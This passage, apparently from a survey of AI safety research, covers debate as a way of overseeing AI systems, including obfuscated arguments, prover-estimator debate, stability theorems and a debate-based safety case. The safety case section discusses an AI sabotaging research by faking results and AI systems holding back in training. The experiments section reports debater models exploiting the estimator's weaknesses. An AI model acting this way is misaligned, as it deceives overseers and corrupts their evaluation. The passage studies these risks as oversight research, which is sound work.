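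The judge could find the false step by checking all 100, but then wouldn't need the debate. The false step becomes even harder to find if the debaters split the chosen step into 100 smaller ones, then pick one of those and split it the same way. The full argument then has a million final steps, and a random path reaches the false one in one debate out of a million.

Some arguments are easier to check because a few errors wouldn't make their conclusions wrong. If a conclusion could be wrong only when at least 30 of the argument's 100 steps were false, checking ten random steps would find a false step in the argument for a wrong conclusion about 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if the argument is small enough to search or can survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument, because experts are often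 right to be confident about things they couldn't prove step by step to a layperson.

### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to stop splitting arguments. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one AI writes out its complete argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

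Obfuscation fails here because every step is written out and simple enough for a person to judge. If an argument has 100 steps, the opponent goes through all of them and the judge looks at one. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest AI does about *T* log *T* work, while the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*. The honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

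The theorems need several conditions:

- The AI can write out the full argument, in steps that people could check if they had enough time.
- Both AI systems can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
- Each AI can question a separate copy of the other, as in the saved-copy rule. (A version without this rule covers computations that need little memory.)
- If people's judgements vary, the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in them. If the chance of a "yes" to each question moves by at most *δ*, the chance of a "yes" at the end may move by at most *Kδ*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*².

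The paper's example of varying judgements is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first AI leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if roughly 75% of them agree that it is clearly flawed. The number of raters doesn't depend on the length of the review, but even with *K* = 1, the published protocol calls for millions of samples of one judgement. That number probably reflects the proof more than what a real debate would need.

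The first condition is the most restrictive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's computation may be short while the version people can judge is far too long to write out. The debaters would then have to explore the long version by splitting it into parts, and the problem of obfuscated arguments would return. The 2023 paper lists this as an open problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

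In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues went back to splitting arguments but gave the opponent an easier job. One AI, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then has to find a mistake in these probabilities, so the estimator no longer has to find the false step in the argument.

The current version, from July 2026, works like this:

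1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the right answer is "yes", and the prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
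4. A computer draws one combination using these probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. On average, the prover gains if the estimator's old probability differs from the new ones in the direction it named, and loses if the difference goes the other way. The estimator's reward is the exact opposite.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

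Rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so an estimator that lies early and is honest later loses more than it gained.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can answer that exactly one step is false and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. This gives every step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance, which is consistent. A prover that can't find the false step gains nothing on average by disputing these estimates. If it picks a step and says that 99% is too low, then, ignoring the growth in rewards, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining one, which averages to zero. Saying that 99% is too high doesn't help either.

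### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has a part for honest provers and a part for dishonest ones. Let *d* be the number of times the debaters split a claim, and let *ρ* measure how fragile the argument is.

- **Completeness:** if the prover knows the answer to every subclaim and can split the question in a stable way, it can earn at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
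- **Soundness:** for every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most *P*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*, where *P* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A larger estimator makes *η* smaller.

A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one could. The prover will answer almost all questions correctly if it settles on its best strategy against an estimator that responds well to whatever the prover does.

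The proof describes a procedure for building that estimator, but nobody can run it because every step needs the right answers. Training would have to find a good estimator in some other way. The estimator's size also grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, and with 100 it is about 10^90. Real debaters would therefore have to split the 100-step argument into a few pieces at a time.

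An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the new version lists them as authors.

### What stability rules out

An argument is *ρ*-stable if small errors about the subclaims can't cause a much larger error about the conclusion. More exactly, if the chance of being wrong about each subclaim is at most *ε*, the chance of being wrong about the conclusion is at most *ρε*.

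Suppose that all 100 steps are true and the prover is honest. A dishonest estimator can still say, as before, that one step is false, that each has a 99% chance of being true, and that the conclusion is certainly wrong. Its estimate for the conclusion is now completely wrong, but its estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point. The prover can object that 99% is too low, but it gains just 0.01. Here *ρ* is 100, so the next round's rewards would have to be 100 times as large to make up for the lie.

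Scientific evidence can be much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result, so *ρ* is 4. Getting a useful training signal takes roughly *ρ*^*d* debates, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting. With three rounds, that is 64 debates for the drug and a million for an argument that needs all 100 of its parts to be true in every round.

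If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when it is right. The protocol is then still safe, but it isn't useful. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reports that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom. But somebody has to determine that the evidence is independent, unlike, for example, three newspaper articles that repeat the same press release.

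### Whether stability is the old problem renamed

Beth Barnes, commenting on that post, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty in 2020 was to distinguish long, fragile, honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. The new protocol rejects both, and Barnes didn't think it solved the original examples. Jacob Pfau of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked why she wasn't more encouraged. He expected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that they threaten only a protocol's usefulness. Irving agreed with Barnes.

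Barnes seems right that the assumption contains most of the old difficulty. She and Christiano had already written that people could trust an argument that is robust to a few flaws, and stability is a precise version of that condition. But the precision made it possible to prove more, and in October 2026 Li, Xun and colleagues used stability in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* to work out the limits of any debate of this kind.

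*ρ* equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists had already studied. To calculate it, each subclaim is given a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. *ρ* is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. If a conclusion needs 100 steps, an error in any one of them overturns it, so each step must weigh 1 and the sum is 100. If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, overturning the majority takes 17 errors, so each favourable study can weigh 1/17 and the sum is about 3.9.

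This leads to a simpler protocol. The opponent works out the weights, and the prover loses at once if they add up to more than an agreed limit *ρ*. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the prover's answer is wrong, its false subclaims weigh at least 1 in total, so the opponent picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*, even without knowing which subclaims are false. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the 2025 theorem only covers an average over many questions. Each side's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does.

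Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol, whatever its debate rules, can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and knows nothing about how people reach them. For an argument that needs 100 separate steps, a judge who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least 90 checks.

There are two ways around the stability requirement. Somebody might find a more robust argument for the same conclusion, or a protocol might use some knowledge of how human judgement works. Protocols in classical computer science use the code of the program that checks a proof, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could use human judgement in the same way. Using one AI instead of two doesn't obviously help. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols with a single prover, but according to Li and colleagues, one of its two main conditions is a special case of the stability requirement.

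Stability is partly the old problem restated, but the restatement let researchers settle much of it. Stable arguments have a protocol that works, and for fragile ones, researchers have proved that random checking is about as good as any other method, as long as human judgement remains a black box. ARC never had comparable results for ontology identification, where nobody could define a correct translation. Barnes and Christiano began with a failure they had seen in real debates and published examples of it, so other people could check whether a new protocol handled them. Later researchers expressed the problem as a number, so a colleague could find a mistake in a theorem about it. ARC's closest equivalent is its estimation contest.

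The theorems cover only what an AI can defend with an argument. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that the hardest part of ELK would remain even if debate succeeded. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the related concern that an AI's main advantage over people may come more from facts it has learned about the world than from its ability to compute. It proposes putting learning at the centre of the theory.

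### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does AI research inside a company. The AI works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, then the company resets the datacentre. The main danger the paper considers is that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

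Their case needs four claims, which divide up the remaining work:

| Claim | What was missing in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can | A way to detect an AI that avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them |
| An AI that debates well gives mostly correct answers | Evidence that real questions have stable arguments, and that the judges have no systematic biases |
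| The AI stays as accurate after deployment | A substitute for continued training in settings where one mistake could be disastrous |
| A few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm | A way to rule out subtle sabotage spread over a long period |

For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impossibly large process that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. Debate has to give nearly the same answers as this process, and the answers have to stay correct despite small disturbances to the process. The second requirement is the stability assumption, and they left the space for its evidence blank. Even the full process could be wrong, because a debater might use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and judges who see only the last subclaim wouldn't notice.

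According to UK AISI's forum version of the sketch, debate still needs three things to solve outer alignment: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human judgements, and a guarantee that AI systems don't hold back in training. Nobody knew how to provide that guarantee, but one suggestion was to use heuristic explanations, which ARC is still trying to find.

Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticises alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify systems that are already built. In industries where failures can kill people, engineers use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

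### Experiments in 2026

Developers would probably need AI models to imitate human judges, because training takes far more debates than people could read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this will work. It separates the effect of each debate from what the judge already believed, and finds that people corrected their mistakes after a debate but weaker AI models did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about AI judges. It compares debate with showing the judge only the answer and with consultancy, where a single AI advises the judge, and finds that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models.

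A correct verdict may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can say only accurate things, lead the judge to the right answer, and still influence how the judge interprets the evidence.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model to play the prover and the estimator. The questions were about passages several thousand words long, and stronger models acted as the judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth, to give the estimator time to respond. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that revealed nothing, rather than learning to reason truthfully.

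Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the strategies that the theory rewards and those that training finds, and say the model's size isn't the only cause. Their experiment can't really show this, since the model was tiny by 2026 standards and sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to be accurate instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward. But they did test whether ordinary training can find a good estimator, which the theorem leaves open.

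Whether real questions have stable arguments is a separate matter. Pfau has suggested studying this with debates about a textbook proof that the debaters can see and the judge can't. The debaters would argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem, and would have to rely on what makes a proof natural or clear. He chose this task partly because it resembles giving research advice, and he says it is unclear what independent evidence would look like there.
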